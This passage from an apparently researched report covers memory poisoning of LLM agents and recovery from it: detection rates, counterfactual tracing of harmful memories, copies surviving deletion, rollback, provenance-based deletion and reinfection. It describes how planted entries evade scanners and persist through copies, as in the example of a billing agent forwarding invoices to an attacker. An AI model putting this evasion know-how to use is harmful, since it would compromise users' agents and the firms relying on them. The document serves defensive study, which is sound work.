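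Scanners have a similar weakness. OWASP's Agent Memory Guard checks memory entries for signs of injection and leaked secrets. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory*, a security vendor's newsletter, reports that the tool caught 92.5 per cent of attacks with no false alarms. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, used the same detectors to clean a memory full of plausible false statements, and they scored 0.036 on a scale where doing nothing scores 0. Both results can be true if the first test consisted mainly of attacks with recognisable signs.

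Ahad and colleagues wrote their planted documents to pass safety filters, and four classifiers detected none of them. Another defence, A-MemGuard, missed half of the planted documents and blocked 80 per cent of legitimate compliance documents. Those legitimate documents closely resembled the attack, so the false-alarm rate would probably be lower for ordinary notes.

Changes to settings files are easier to detect. Tenable recommends recording a hash (a short fingerprint) of each file and checking that it still matches before an agent starts work. This would reveal even a new hook that looks like normal configuration. The check can't distinguish an attack from a colleague's legitimate edit, so Tenable also recommends that someone review every change. The first hash must come from a clean file. The check also misses an attack that replaces only the script an existing hook runs, because the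 settings file stays the same. Tenable gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

### Tracing harm back to a memory

A detector that looks for suspicious sequences in tool logs raises too many false alarms to be used alone. Leong calculates that if 1 per cent of sessions contained an attack, at most 3.85 per cent of the detector's alerts would be real, or about 25 false alarms for each attack. Leong earlier recommended the detector as a first filter but has withdrawn that advice. A check on the recipient flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and the detector and recipient check together still flagged 45 per cent.

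A more direct method is to repeat the harmful request without a particular memory. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, do this for each memory the agent retrieved and calculate its influence:

I(m) = h(y) − h(y₋ₘ)

Here y is the agent's original response, y₋ₘ is its response without memory m, and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. If the billing agent stops forwarding invoices when the planted preference is removed, that preference scores 1. But if the agent retrieves two copies of the preference, removing either one alone may change nothing, in which case both score 0.

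Tan and colleagues add a second score, for entries that contradict similar ones, to find memories that this test misses. They delete the entries with the highest combined scores. When 15 to 20 per cent of the memory was poisoned, 50 to 83 per cent of attacks succeeded before this cleaning. Afterwards, none succeeded in five of the six tests, and 10 per cent succeeded in the other. When about a quarter of the memory was poisoned, 40 to 87 per cent of attacks still succeeded after the cleaning. At that level, the planted entries support one another and no longer stand out.

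The good results also depend on giving the influence score 60 per cent of the weight. When its weight was 40 or 80 per cent, 19 to 40 per cent of attacks survived. An investigator would not know the best weight in advance. The investigator must also have noticed the harm, and must either know which memories the agent retrieved or be able to repeat the search.

Ahad and colleagues tested another counterfactual method, which found the responsible entry 87.5 per cent of the time with no false alarms. A method that examined only the documents' content never found it. The test had only 25 scenarios, so it could have missed a moderate false-alarm rate.

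### When deleting the entry is not enough

Deleting a single known entry usually works. When Gao and colleagues deleted the planted entry and repeated the search, more than 90 per cent of the previously poisoned responses became clean at each of three difficulty levels.

But the agent may already have copied the instruction. The table covers the later tasks in Yang and colleagues' MemoryDojo tests in which GPT-5.6-Luna received any planted content, and shows the percentage in which searches returned copies.

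| Memory system | Ordinary text: copies only | Copies and original | Optimised text: copies only | Copies and original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.0 | 31.7 | 13.3 | 49.6 |
| Graphiti | 5.5 | 12.7 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| Letta | 1.7 | 21.0 | 0.6 | 52.9 |
| Mem0 | 0.9 | 21.0 | 4.3 | 41.7 |
| Memora | 6.6 | 31.1 | 12.5 | 39.8 |

Copies were present in 18 to 40 per cent of these tasks with ordinary text and 37 to 63 per cent with optimised text, depending on the memory system. Deleting only the original would have left those copies behind. These are not reinfection rates, because the benchmark did not test deletion. Deleting the original early would have prevented some of the copying, and deleting it late might have led the search to return copies it had previously ranked too low.

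A harmless entry can also cause an agent to load planted text. In one run, Memora's search returned a harmless fact linked to the poisoned record rather than the record itself. Memora then added the whole record to the agent's context. A user who reviewed only the short facts would have seen nothing wrong.

The user could instead ask the agent to clean its own memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench*, using 310 cases and 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The request did not identify the planted entry. Where planting had succeeded, the agents removed or neutralised the attacker's instruction in 86.3 per cent of cases, kept every required legitimate memory in 62.5 per cent, and did both in 56.1 per cent. A test that checked only whether the instruction was gone would therefore have made the repairs look much better than they were.

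The harness made a large difference. With the memory system A-MEM, agents completed both parts of the repair in 88 to 93 per cent of cases on OpenClaw but only 21 to 49 per cent on HERMES. A company that moves the same memory system to another harness can't assume that a repair method will work equally well there.

### Expiry, rollback and reset

An expiry date limits a foothold's dwell time even if nobody finds it. However, useful facts, such as a user's allergy, also expire unless the user confirms them again. Copying can also defeat the limit if the harness gives each copy a new date. Some systems only make old memories less likely to appear in searches, which *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes from deletion. The paper also describes Kumiho, which keeps old versions for auditing but normally leaves them out of searches.

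Rollback returns the whole memory to an earlier snapshot. It removes the planted entry and its copies together, so the defender doesn't have to find each one. But the snapshot has to predate the injection. In Schneider's example, a company that kept snapshots for 30 days would have no clean one left by April. The agent also loses everything it has learned since the snapshot. If it saves five useful memories a day, going back eight weeks deletes 280 of them.

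Restoring an agent's memory does not undo what the agent did elsewhere. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes this limit for ChronoMem, a system that restores memory snapshots. The attacker keeps any invoices already received, and any address the attacker added to a separate trust list remains there.

A full reset doesn't require a clean snapshot or knowing when the injection happened, but it deletes all of the user's memories. The user could export them first and restore the ones that look safe, but a planted preference may look safe too.

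### Deleting everything from a bad source

If each entry has a provenance record, the defender can delete only what came from an untrusted source. Munirathinam compared this with six other recovery procedures on PurgeBench, which plants 30 hostile entries of five kinds. The score is

RC = HM(E, K) × R

where E measures how much of the attacker's material the procedure removes, K how much useful memory it keeps, and R how well it prevents the material from returning. HM is the harmonic mean, which is close to zero if either value is. Doing nothing and deleting everything therefore both score zero.

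Deletion by source scored highest, at 0.64, and removed four of the five kinds of hostile entry. It did not remove the fifth, an instruction inside an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source, which no procedure could remove automatically without destroying the useful part. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. If the five kinds were equally common, removing four of them would allow a score of up to 0.89, so the procedure must also have lost some useful memory or let some hostile material return. Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the memory format that supplies the provenance records, so independent tests would be valuable.

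A source can influence entries that don't name it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists logs, summaries, embeddings, cached prompts, shared memories and skills as places where deleted information may survive. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), models could still recover information from a derived entry after its source was deleted. Deleting everything derived from the source prevented this completely, but the test had a perfect record of which entries came from which sources. A defender has no such record when a summary has blended several sources without listing them.

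*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes withdrawing all derived entries, then restoring only repaired ones whose sources are valid. The agent cannot use a contaminated summary during the repair, but it also has to work without the legitimate material in that summary.

This loss can be severe if each memory depends on a whole session. The memory-security survey reports an experiment in which forgetting 1 per cent of conversation turns deleted 73.0 per cent of the derived memories when the model had summarised entire sessions, but only 3.8 per cent when it had summarised four turns at a time. A score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. Developers can therefore lose much less in later repairs by storing smaller pieces with their own source records.

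### Preventing reinfection

If the infected email is still in the inbox after the memory is cleaned, the agent may save the same preference again. The defender needs to quarantine the email, web page or shared file before restoring the agent's access to it. If nobody can identify the source, blocking new memories from outside content would reduce the risk while the investigation continues.

An attacker can also use stolen credentials, such as the GitHub tokens that the Mini Shai-Hulud worm used to spread, to restore a foothold. Tenable advises developers to replace their tokens immediately after installing an untrusted package, without waiting for proof of compromise. Otherwise, a developer could repair one computer and then download the hostile settings again from a shared project.

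### What products and response plans provide

Memory is easiest to inspect when it is stored in ordinary text files. Users can read and copy files such as CLAUDE.md, and can restore earlier versions if they keep the files under version control. ChatGPT and Gemini list saved memories, but a list of current entries does not by itself show what the agent copied or which actions an entry caused. Amazon Bedrock lets customers choose how long it keeps session summaries.

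Developers' tools vary more. Agent Memory Guard can restore an earlier memory state. When Munirathinam tested Cognee, an open-source memory system, it did not give outside programs the identifier they needed to delete a single record. A company should check for such limits before an incident, because if it can't delete single records, it could have to clear much more than the planted entry.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, includes a plan for responding to memory injection in its *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026). CoSAI's plans cover detection, assessment, containment and recovery, according to its *Defending AI Systems*. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, advises organisations to log prompts, tool calls, retrieved sources and plugin changes, because the evidence may otherwise disappear.

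Following Schneider's advice, the firm would first isolate the compromised billing agent and revoke its credentials. It should then save a copy of the agent's memory and logs, because deleting the planted preference also deletes evidence of where the invoices went. After the repair, the firm can disable outgoing mail and test the agent with the original billing request. It should repeat the test, because any remaining copy of the planted preference may activate only occasionally.
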